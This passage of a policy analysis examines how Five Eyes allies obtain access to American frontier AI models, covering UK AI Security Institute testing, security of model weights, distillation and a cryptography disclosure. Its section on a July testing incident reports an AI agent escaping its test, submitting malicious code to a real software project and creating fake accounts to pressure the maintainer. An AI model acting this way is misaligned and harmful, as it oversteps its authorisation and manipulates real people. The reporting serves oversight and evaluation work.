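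The ministers also discussed which characteristics of a model "may require additional government scrutiny". This could matter more than the line on access, because if the five countries agreed on what makes a model dangerous, an American restriction would surprise the other four less, and they could argue about it in advance. But in Sydney the ministers only discussed the question, and the American threshold is classified.

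### Who is a trusted partner?

The agencies' 60 days to design the scheme ran out on 1 August. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described trusted-partner status, which gives access to the most advanced models before their public release, as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. But people outside the administration were confused about the programme.

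Several groups had used the term "trusted partners" for different things, which is part of the trouble. Anthropic used it for its Glasswing members, and OpenAI for the first users of GPT-5.6. Lutnick used it for the organisations in his annex, while in the executive order it meant those that a developer and the government would choose together. The term clearly allowed for countries only in the G7 talks.

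Because of these differences, a government that wants access could win one approval and still be blocked or delayed elsewhere. Canada could persuade Anthropic that its power grid belongs in Glasswing, but the Commerce Department could still leave it off a list. Even with Commerce's approval, Canada might have to wait for the NSA to finish its own preview. Neither the executive order nor the Sydney communiqué explains how a foreign government could qualify, what security rules it would have to meet, or whom it could ask for reasons if it failed. The UKUSA appendices, though secret, gave Canada and Australia at least that much information about sharing intelligence.

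Access can take months to arrange. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, more than three months after Anthropic first agreed to give it access. Export controls were in force for less than three weeks of that time. When testing began, Anthropic already had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

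## The UK AI Security Institute: early access to models Britain does not control

While the EU's cybersecurity agency waited months to try Mythos 5, the British government had long been examining American models before they went on sale. It does this through the AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The arrangement is probably the closest any ally has come to second-party status in AI, but in September 2026 a White House request was enough to interrupt it.

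### How the institute gets its access

Britain set up the institute in 2023, around the time it hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. The institute grew out of a government taskforce with £100 million in initial funding, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, repeats Bloomberg's description of it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

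The leading developers voluntarily let the institute test their models. In 2025 the British government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, but these are statements of intent and do not oblige either company to hand over a particular model.

The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* explains that the institute often tests models with some of their safety filters switched off and with access to the open internet. Ordinary customers do not get this kind of access. Filters can hide capabilities that a hacker could later use by getting around the filters or stealing the weights. In its published hacking tests, the institute has a model attack a simulated network and records how far it gets. These tests require neither a copy of the weights nor a view of the model's inner workings, so the developer can end the access at any time.

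The US government used to treat this as shared work. In 2024 the institute agreed to cooperate with its new American counterpart, and late that year the two jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before launch.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google bought it in 2014, so an American company has the final say over its models. British ministers have more ways to put pressure on DeepMind than on a company in San Francisco, because its offices and many of its researchers are in Britain. That does not mean Britain could rely on it as a supplier in a dispute with the United States. According to Butcher, DeepMind was one of three companies whose unreleased models the institute could test again in October. But reports of the original American request name only OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is unclear whether DeepMind had ever stopped sharing its models.

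### What Britain offers in return

Britain mainly contributes expertise. The AI Security Institute has measured the hacking ability of AI models since 2023 and has had to build harder tests as the models improve. In April 2026 it tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just announced. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test.

In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Before April 2025, no model could complete the institute's expert-level challenges. Mythos Preview completed them in 73 per cent of its attempts.

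Each of these challenges tests one skill, but a real attack may require dozens of steps across many machines. So the institute also built a cyber range, a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, and did so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

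Mythos Preview failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office systems it had to get through first, so the failure is weak evidence of whether it could attack the equipment itself. The institute had also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and expected better results with a higher cap.

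The institute's ranges had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access, not that it could break into well-defended ones.

A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Repeated tests also let the institute measure the speed of progress. In November 2025 it estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much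 better than even the faster trend predicted.

Developers run such tests themselves, but a company has a stake in the results, so outsiders give more weight to a government body's findings. The institute can also find problems that the company missed. In 2025 its testers and their American counterparts found a way past Anthropic's safeguards that worked for many kinds of harmful request, and Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of fixing only that flaw. The institute publishes its testing toolkit, Inspect, as open-source software. It can also call on the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, so American companies indirectly get some of the expertise that made Britain valuable to the NSA.

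### The July incident

The institute's methods also carry risks. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine hacking test. The institute had run the same challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an AI agent had acted against real people and organisations on the internet without authorisation. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and the institute published an account a week later.

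In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that the attempt did no real harm. The institute has since tightened its isolation and monitoring of models under test, and Anthropic did its own analysis of why the model behaved this way. In September the institute reported similar behaviour by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but only in simulations. Constantin reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) that the model attempted such attacks in 29.2 per cent of them.

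An American official could cite the incident as a reason not to give foreign testers a powerful model with its filters off. But the incident also helps Britain's case, because the developer learned something about its product from it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next models raised the company's estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from very low to low, citing recent disclosures about how models had acted in cybersecurity evaluations. The institute's account was one of those disclosures and probably contributed to the change.

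### September: a model the institute did not get

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. As with the previous pair, Fable went on general sale and only vetted users had direct access to Mythos. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 for testing before the launch, the first time Anthropic had left it out. The Financial Times reported that similar American organisations did get access. METR, an American research group, had tested the new model's ability to speed up AI research.

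British testers could still buy access to Fable 5.1 like anyone else. But its safeguards block many requests related to hacking, including some harmless ones, so their tests would have measured the safeguards as much as the model.

People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). By 9 September, Anthropic had not explained the decision or connected it with the institute's findings, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026). The July incident was an obvious possible reason, since it had involved the previous Mythos.

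A better explanation appeared on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

The timing was awkward. On 22 September President Trump had met Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer as prime minister, at the United Nations in New York. The same day, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The American request reportedly covered these models too (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

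Nobody has published the date of the request, so it is not certain that it caused Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1. Butcher says the White House acted first and Anthropic responded. Anthropic's launch announcement fits that account, since it limited Mythos 5.1 to "a set of U.S. organizations" and said the company was working with the government to add domestic and international partners. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

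### The American reason

A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to review new models first to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. Asked to justify this, the official replied, "Because they're American companies," and added that the policy had applied to every new frontier model.

There is a sensible argument for delaying wider access. If a new model can find holes in American government networks, Washington would like to close them before more people can use it. Each extra tester also adds some risk of a leak, and the July incident had shown that a test can get out of hand. Under the executive order of 2 June, the US government already planned to see the strongest models first, and the September request put the British institute among those who had to wait.

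The institute is a small risk compared with the other places a model could leak from. Britain already holds American intercepts that would do great damage if they leaked. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, told The Guardian in October that the AI companies themselves could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, a model is most likely to leak from its developer's own computers, and keeping it from British testers would not prevent that.

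The claim that this had always been the policy is also hard to reconcile with the institute's role in June, when it helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The claim could still be true if American testers also went first then, but British testers at least got their turn before that release, which they did not with Mythos 5.1.

Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, publicly acknowledged that it had not had access to Anthropic's model, Stan reported. The Commerce Department's June order had cited statutes, which a company or a court could examine, but in September Washington simply asked. The institute could do little more than acknowledge its lack of access, because it had only a memorandum of understanding and nothing to enforce. Under the 1956 text of the UKUSA agreement, by contrast, the NSA needed British consent to exclude even a single set of intercepts from the exchange.

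### How the access came back

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed course and developers could again give the institute early access. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither government announced new terms, so there is no known barrier to another request like the first.

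The Telegraph credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Starmer's government had also lobbied in June, without success. The simplest explanation for the difference is that Britain asked for much less in October. It wanted one team of specialists to see models early, whereas in June it had wanted British users exempted from a national security order.

The institute's expertise probably helped as well, because readmitting it gave the Americans another set of tests, by people whose findings their companies already used. No report gives this as the reason for the reversal, however, and there are other possible explanations. The administration was becoming more interested in AI safety at the time, so it may already have been moving toward readmitting the institute when Narayan pressed for it. Two days before The Telegraph's report, the administration's new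 AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

Britain's bargaining power also depends on how easily the institute can be replaced. The Commerce Department has its own AI testers, and METR and other private groups do similar work in the United States. Walsh made the same observation about British signals intelligence, much of which duplicated American work. The institute therefore has to stay better than the alternatives at something the developers want, and it can do that only if it keeps getting new models to practise on. A long exclusion would have weakened its skills, and with them Britain's bargaining power to regain access.

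The interruption lasted about 40 days, if it began with Mythos 5.1. At the doubling time the institute estimated in February, AI hacking ability would grow by about a fifth in that period. The loss of access was probably tolerable, though it may have affected as many as four new models. The institute also kept publishing while the request was in force, releasing its results for GPT-6 Astra on 29 September.

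### GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2

OpenAI's next major release is good evidence that access returned. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute tested an early version of the model between 10 and 13 November, a few days before the launch. OpenAI had again allowed the institute to switch off the model's cyber safeguards.

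The institute used a new range, Zero Energy, which it spent five months designing and building with the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The builders of earlier ranges had left a weak path for the models to find, but Zero Energy had no such path. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the new range's builders tried to make a network that followed good security practice, then watched whether a model could find a way in that they had not thought of.

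GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. It took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs but took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had announced in June, failed every time. De Zoete wrote that the institute had expected the range to "hold for a lot longer". The models also built and repaired their own hacking tools during the attacks, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

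The test was still easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The safeguards were also switched off, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with the model. But the jump from no successes to 12 out of 12 on the same range is too large for the setup error to explain easily, especially since the older Astra also succeeded every time. The institute considered the results consistent with OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

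There is much less evidence for Anthropic. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains how organisations doing defensive or biomedical work can apply for the less restricted version. It is unclear whether the institute saw either model before the launch. The first published results from Zero Energy cover only OpenAI's models, and the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes testing other companies' models as future work. That could mean Anthropic was still withholding access, or just that the institute had not had time to test its models.

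### Testing a model and using it

The British government learned in November that a model about to go on sale could break into a network built to good standards. It could not use that pre-release copy to search hospital computers for the same weaknesses. To do that, it must separately get an ordinary account or a place in a programme such as Glasswing. Narayan's plans in October included using frontier AI to protect government departments against cyberattacks, but the institute's agreements would not by themselves supply the models.

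The knowledge is still useful to people who will never use the model. When the institute published the Zero Energy results on 1 December, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. A government without its own testers would have had to rely on what OpenAI chose to publish or an ally chose to share.

Most of the other Five Eyes countries are closer to that position. Canada founded an AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and Australia announced one a year later. Neither is known for pre-release testing on a scale close to Britain's. New Zealand has even less in place, and it was the only Five Eyes member that did not join when governments launched an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024.

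The AI Security Institute announced a deeper partnership with its Australian counterpart in May 2026. This resembles the early UKUSA arrangements, in which Australia dealt with the Americans through London. The partnership could spare Australia from building every test itself. But Britain can share its methods much more freely than the models, which belong to American companies. If Washington asked those companies to stop sharing with Britain, Australia would also lose this route to the models. The institute's partnerships extend beyond the Five Eyes to Germany, with which it published a joint statement on AI safety and security in June.

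## How sharing a model differs from sharing intelligence

In September the White House stopped Britain's early tests of American models with a request to two companies. Companies own these models, whereas the NSA and GCHQ each share intelligence that their own staff have collected. Ownership is one of seven differences that would shape an inner circle for AI. The others are commercial value, what allies can offer in return, what allies keep after access is cut off, how easily a thief can copy what is shared, what the provider learns from its use, and who controls where it goes next.

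### Owners, customers and contributors

The director of the NSA can promise an ally the agency's output and keep the promise, because government staff produce it. But private companies produce frontier models. The US government can forbid a company to supply an ally, as it did in June, but it has no standing arrangement to require Anthropic or OpenAI to do so. An ally therefore needs the continuing consent of both the company and the government.

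The government is also more involved with unreleased models than its public rules suggest. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays an Axios report that the NSA reviews these models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release. The administration has reportedly rejected or pulled back several. Britain might benefit from the NSA's role, since GCHQ has a much closer relationship with the NSA than with the Commerce Department. But an ally that fails to get a model may never find out whether the NSA held it back or the company did not offer it.

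AI companies sell their models commercially, whereas intercepts have almost no market price. In September, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). They had to persuade investors that their businesses were growing fast and governments that their models were not too dangerous. OpenAI was about to release its Astra model widely but planned to limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

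Commercial pressure would make an inner circle of allies easier to join and harder to keep exclusive. A company that sells access to its model wants foreign customers and has a reason to lobby for them, as Nvidia and Microsoft did when they objected to the 2025 chip rule. Allies had no such help in signals intelligence. But the same company has little reason to hand over weights, because it cannot charge for each use of a copy it does not host. It will also want to sell to rich countries outside the circle, such as Switzerland, which is a bigger market than New Zealand.

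In return for intelligence, the smaller Five Eyes members offered mostly territory, staff and close integration with the NSA. Bosticco (2026), in *Why the United States Needs Europe*, argues that Europe too has something to offer in AI, as a vast market and a co-producer of American technology. On this view, Washington should give allies a stake in building the technology instead of exploiting their dependence.

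The best examples of co-production are mostly outside the Five Eyes, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips and the Taiwanese factories that use them. Britain's main contribution is testing, which American bodies can also do. If contributions decided membership, the Netherlands would qualify well before New Zealand.

Allies' contributions to AI also reach the United States less directly than their intelligence does. An Australian listening post sent intelligence to the NSA, which knew exactly what it would lose if the post closed. A Dutch chipmaking machine goes to a factory, whose chips go to an American designer and then to an AI developer. The Dutch government can restrict exports of the machines, but supplying them gives it no claim on the developer's model.

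### What an ally keeps after a cut-off

An ally that receives an intelligence report keeps it. If the NSA stopped sharing, GCHQ would still have its files of decrypted messages and everything its analysts had learned from them. Some of that material would stay useful for years. In 1948, Soviet telegrams from the middle of the Second World War were still exposing spies in Canberra. Other intelligence, such as a missile warning for Kyiv, loses its value within minutes.

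Hosted access is more like the missile warning, in that it ends when the provider closes the account. In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, Reiners (2026) says that the brief shut-off of American models increased Europe's desire for AI sovereignty. After losing access, an ally keeps the work it has already done. A Belgian bank that used Mythos to find a flaw in its software still has the repair, but it cannot use Mythos to check later versions, and software changes often.

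An ally that holds a model's weights, by contrast, can keep running the model whatever Washington decides. But its copy will fall behind newer models, and in hacking this happens fast. In February the AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking ability. At that rate, the newest model would be nearly six times as capable as a frozen copy after a year. OpenAI's June model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never got into the institute's Zero Energy network, but the company's two newer Astra models did.

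An ally holding June's weights could therefore have searched its own network, found nothing, and still been vulnerable to an attacker with a newer model. The old copy would still work nearly as well as before for translating documents or drafting reports. Holding weights protects an ally well for routine work or during a short dispute, but much less well for cyber defence during a long one.

### Theft and the ally's data centre

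Someone who steals an intelligence report learns what it contains and perhaps how the agency got it, whereas stolen model weights can keep producing new work for anyone with enough computers to run them. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes. They would fit on a pocket-sized drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer them in about four and a half hours.

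The available evidence suggests that the companies could not stop a determined state. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the AI Security Institute, said so flatly in October, Butcher reported. On 4 December the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI remained vulnerable to state hackers. According to Constantin, American intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption, and the companies still secure and police themselves. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said both had tightened security around their most capable models, but did not explain how. None of this measures the companies' defences, but Irving had worked closely with their models and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

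The case against giving allies a copy of a model is weaker when the developer's own security is poor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hostile state has a 50 per cent chance of stealing a model from its developer and a 10 per cent chance of stealing it from each of four allies. If the attempts are independent, giving the allies copies raises the chance of at least one theft from 50 to about 67 per cent. If the developer's defences were perfect, the same copies would raise it from zero to about 34 per cent, an increase twice as large. Common security rules would therefore matter more as American companies improve their own security.

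Hurel and colleagues offer a starting point for such rules. Besides theft, their list of risks includes stolen credentials, accidental exposure, tampering with the model, and access that persists. They ground their safeguards in established principles, including giving each person the least access that the job requires, assuming that an intruder is already inside, and setting time limits. They wrote these for private evaluators, but the principles would translate into fairly definite demands on an ally's data centre:

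- Administrators could keep the servers running without being able to read or export the weights.
- The weights would stay encrypted except inside the chips that use them.
- Everyone with access would pass vetting to a common standard, and the ally would promptly withdraw access from people who left.
- The outgoing connection would be deliberately slow.

Slowing the connection helps protect the weights because answers are much smaller than the weights. A line limited to one megabit per second can carry about 30,000 tokens of text a second, enough for a large number of analysts, but would take about six months to leak two terabytes of weights. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

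Time limits are harder for an ally to accept. If the weights run only with a digital key that the United States renews every month, a stolen copy soon becomes useless, but so does the ally's copy if the United States declines to renew the key. This would restore much of the American control that the ally hoped to escape by holding the weights itself.

The released text of the UKUSA agreement does not provide for inspections, but the United States would probably want to inspect allies that held model weights. An ally could reasonably reply that American companies should accept inspections too, since it would be odd to demand better security from allies than from those companies.

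### Usage logs and isolated clouds

An agency that sends a report to an ally learns little about how the ally uses it. UKUSA partners did tell each other their priorities, but each wrote its own account of them. An ally using a hosted model, however, has to send every question to the developer's computers.

Those questions could reveal a lot. If an economics ministry asks for the weak points in an American tariff proposal, the request exposes its negotiating position before the talks begin. If a cyber agency submits the control software of a particular dam, the submission shows the agency's concerns and the software's weaknesses. Even without the text of the requests, a log of accounts, times and volumes gives useful information. A sudden rise in late-night requests from a defence ministry's Persian translators would show an observer where to look. This is traffic analysis, which American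 and British codebreakers were already practising on foreign radio networks in the 1940s.

A contract can forbid the developer from keeping such logs, but the ally cannot easily check, and the developer must also obey American law. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American investigators demand data from an American provider wherever the provider stores it. Foreign governments are uneasy about this power, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio has told American diplomats to push back against concerns about the country's data access law, according to EUalive's *Rubio tells diplomats to defend U.S. data access law*. There is no evidence that American agencies have used a model's logs to study an ally, but the NSA did rank Germany's economic policy among its intelligence interests, and such logs would serve that interest.

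An isolated government cloud removes most of this exposure. The model runs in a data centre with no connection to the public internet, only cleared users can access it, and their questions and logs stay inside. The developer cannot close an account there remotely. But the data centre now holds the weights, so it needs all the protection described above. The ally still depends on the developer for newer models and perhaps on an American cloud company for repairs.

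It matters who employs the administrators, because the US government can order an American company to withdraw its staff. The European Union wants to rely less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for sensitive uses, but IO+'s *EU wants to exclude U.S. tech. Defense warns of risks* (2026) reports that Europe's defence sector is warning against this.

Isolation also has a drawback for the developer. Without logs, it cannot see that an ally has started using its model to hack a neighbour or train a rival model.

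### Distillation

In distillation, a trainer saves the answers of a stronger model, the teacher, to a large set of prompts. The trainer then adjusts the weights of a second model, the student, to make it more likely to give the teacher's answer to each prompt. The teacher's weights stay on the developer's computers throughout.

Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, works better when those outputs include more information. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then choosing one. An ordinary customer typically sees only the chosen token, so training minimises −log q(chosen token), where q is the student's probability. Someone who can also see the teacher's probabilities, p, can minimise −Σ p(v) log q(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary. The student then learns from the probabilities the teacher gave to all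 the alternatives at each step.

Under Hurel and colleagues' scheme, testers with grey-box access may see logits, the raw scores a model converts into its output probabilities. Deeper access for testing therefore also makes copying easier. The paper lists "capability reconstruction" as a separate risk from theft, and that category presumably includes distillation.

In intelligence, the nearest equivalent to distillation is an ally that uses an American report to write its own assessment, then gives that assessment to a third country. Originator control forbids this, and markings on the original report show that the rule applies. A distilled model carries no such markings. It may repeat some of the teacher model's habits, but these suggest its origin without proving it, because models also pick up each other's phrases from the internet.

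The number of questions would not necessarily reveal the copying either. A ministry with 50,000 staff who each made five requests a day would collect a million answers in four days of normal work. A developer that could read the prompts might notice that they covered every subject too evenly, but it could not read them in an isolated cloud. No arrangement can therefore fully give both privacy to the ally and control over onward sharing to the provider.

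A student model trained on its teacher's outputs learns mainly what the prompts cover, so copying alone does not make it the teacher's equal. Its owner also needs a good model to start with and the computers to train it. The allies best placed to distil an American model are therefore those, such as France, that already have respectable national models. If such an ally published the student's weights, everyone could download them, including the countries the circle was meant to exclude. A serious agreement on access would need a rule on training with outputs, and enforcement would have to rely on trust, as it mostly does with originator control.

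### The December cryptography disclosure

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had helped them find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The episode is a good test of the comparison because it involved both a powerful model and the kind of secret the Five Eyes agencies have exchanged for eighty years.

American officials were the first to know about the companies' research on breaking encryption. The companies' private talks with the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testers began in the summer, according to the Axios report relayed by Constantin. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and the administration asked them to pause the work. It is unclear whether they all did. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA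 had already imposed a shutdown on this research and proposed rules for resuming it. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 8 December, in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow the research.

On 2 December, the NSA and two other American bodies issued a joint public warning that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026). They named no algorithms and said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA separately told the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Eight American technology companies backed the call after private briefings, according to Political Wire's *Eight Tech Giants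 Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (2026). They included Apple, Amazon and Oracle, which had not reported the discoveries.

At a separate British briefing on 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and that his agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. He would not name the algorithms. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying that questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA". This was the usual form of originator control, applied to a company's discovery.

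The European Union seems to have heard much less. Zerkalo.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026) summarises a Politico report that European officials had to assess the risk and calm the public without enough reliable information. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, expected the most important details to arrive late. The German or French intelligence services may have known more than officials in Brussels because they have their own classified channels.

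Five Eyes membership still had some effect. It brought no exemption when the United States cut off two models in June, but it got Britain a classified briefing in December on what models had found. It is not publicly known when Britain was told, or whether Australia, Canada and New Zealand were told at the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, so allies outside the classified channels cannot work out how long the United States waited. The two companies say they consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when, but their statement does not mention allied governments.

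Britain received the finding but not the model that produced it. The finding may have been enough for defence, because an agency that knows which algorithms are weak can tell hospitals and banks what to replace without repeating the discovery. The British agency kept its existing deadline, the end of 2030, for moving the highest-priority systems to post-quantum encryption, while the two American companies brought their own move forward to the first half of 2027. Whitehouse insisted the British deadlines were not optional. He also said he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness, and that about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. His agency's public advice that week, *Cryptographic agility* (NCSC, 2026), said cryptography was developing faster than organisations were used to.

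A government that receives only the finding cannot use the model to check whether a related cipher has the same weakness, or to test the encryption in its own military radios. It has to ask the Americans, which reveals what it is worried about.

### Sharing findings instead of models

The Five Eyes is better suited to sharing a model's findings than the model itself, at least in the agencies' traditional work. Once a company has reported a weakness, the NSA can classify it, mark it and send it to GCHQ without needing a commercial licence or an account that someone could close. The UKUSA agreement already favoured this kind of exchange, since it gave each founder a firmer claim to the other's decrypted messages than to its methods, and a model that finds weaknesses is much more like a method.

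Whether a finding can replace access to the model also depends on how easily the ally can check it. In July, Anthropic published two attacks found with Mythos Preview, since neither threatened any system in use. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other improved on an existing attack against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026).

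The HAWK attack is easy to verify, according to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). The discoverer can share the code, and anyone can run it against a weaker version of the scheme to check that it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is subtler to verify. A machine-checked proof helps, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means. An ally with good mathematicians could therefore check some findings independently, but one without them would have to trust the American agency.

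UKUSA partners exchanged raw traffic, which let them check each other's analysis by redoing it. A partner that receives findings without the model, the prompts or the failed attempts cannot check them this way.

An ally also gets only the findings that the provider decides to share. The NSA protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so a flaw that others have not found is useful to it until someone fixes it. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws, but Soghoian argues that it favors secrecy. In December the NSA warned the public sooner than the companies had expected. That counts against the worst suspicion, but one case is little evidence about the flaws it has kept secret.

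Sharing findings can be as risky as sharing a model. For example, a stolen description of a weakness in widely used encryption could do as much harm as a stolen model, and it may fit on a few pages.

The larger limitation is that allies mostly want AI to do work for them rather than supply findings. A hospital in Melbourne wants software that reads scans and drafts letters, and an intelligence channel cannot supply that. Sharing outputs could give the Five Eyes early warnings, lists of vulnerabilities and joint assessments like the one in June, which did not refer to any particular AI company, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. That would be valuable and would avoid many of the difficulties with weights and logs, but allies would still need a model.

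Congress considered another approach, in which the five states would make their military AI systems work together without necessarily sharing models. The Senate version of the Five AIs Act, introduced in May 2024, would have given the Pentagon 90 days to set up a working group. The group would have compared the AI systems the five used in defence and intelligence, tested ways to make them interoperable, and studied the risks of running several in tandem. It would also have planned how to test them on combined data, including classified data. Combining data would have let the smaller members contribute something besides money, since each has recordings and images that the others lack.

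In the text recorded by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the foreign participants were to come from a council of the five countries' intelligence watchdogs, even though those watchdogs do not run military AI systems. Another clause left each country in control of the data it produced in joint projects and stated that no other member should have jurisdiction over that data. This would have helped an Australian laboratory worried about American export law, but it would not have helped in June 2026, because no joint project had produced Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

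The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. It assumed that each partner would contribute its own systems, but by 2026 the allies were mostly asking for access to someone else's.

| | Signals intelligence | Frontier models | Consequence for an inner circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | Government agencies | Private companies | An ally needs both a company's and a government's consent |
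| Allied contribution | Sites, intercepts, languages | Markets, chip equipment, testing | The strongest contributors are often outside the Five Eyes |
| After a cut-off | Reports stay, new ones stop | Hosted access ends at once; weights keep running but age | Only weights keep the model itself available |
| Copying and theft | Exposes particular secrets and sources | Stolen weights keep producing new work | Every allied copy needs common security rules |
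| What the provider learns | Little beyond what the ally tells it | Potentially every question, if it hosts the model | Isolated clouds protect the ally but hide misuse |
| Onward sharing | Markings and originator control | Account limits, but distillation leaves no marking | Rules on training with outputs rest largely on trust |
| Commercial value | Almost none | The company's main product | Companies lobby for allied access but also sell to outsiders |

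## Whether an ally should accept access instead of building its own models

An ally without a frontier model can use an American one, try to build its own, or do both. In 2026 American companies mostly offered allies hosted access, which is cheap and up to date but easy to withdraw. The choice depends on how often that access is likely to fail, how much harm a failure would do, and how good a national model would be.

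### What an ally saves

The simplest argument for accepting access is the cost of building frontier models. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield put the cost of a frontier training run in 2024 at $10 million to $100 million, counting only that run's share of the hardware. If past trends continue, a run will cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, and the computer cluster used for it will cost about ten times as much. By 2030 the largest cluster could draw five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. These projections assume that more computing power keeps producing better models. Even if the trend slows, an ally would have to pay again every year or two to stay near the frontier.

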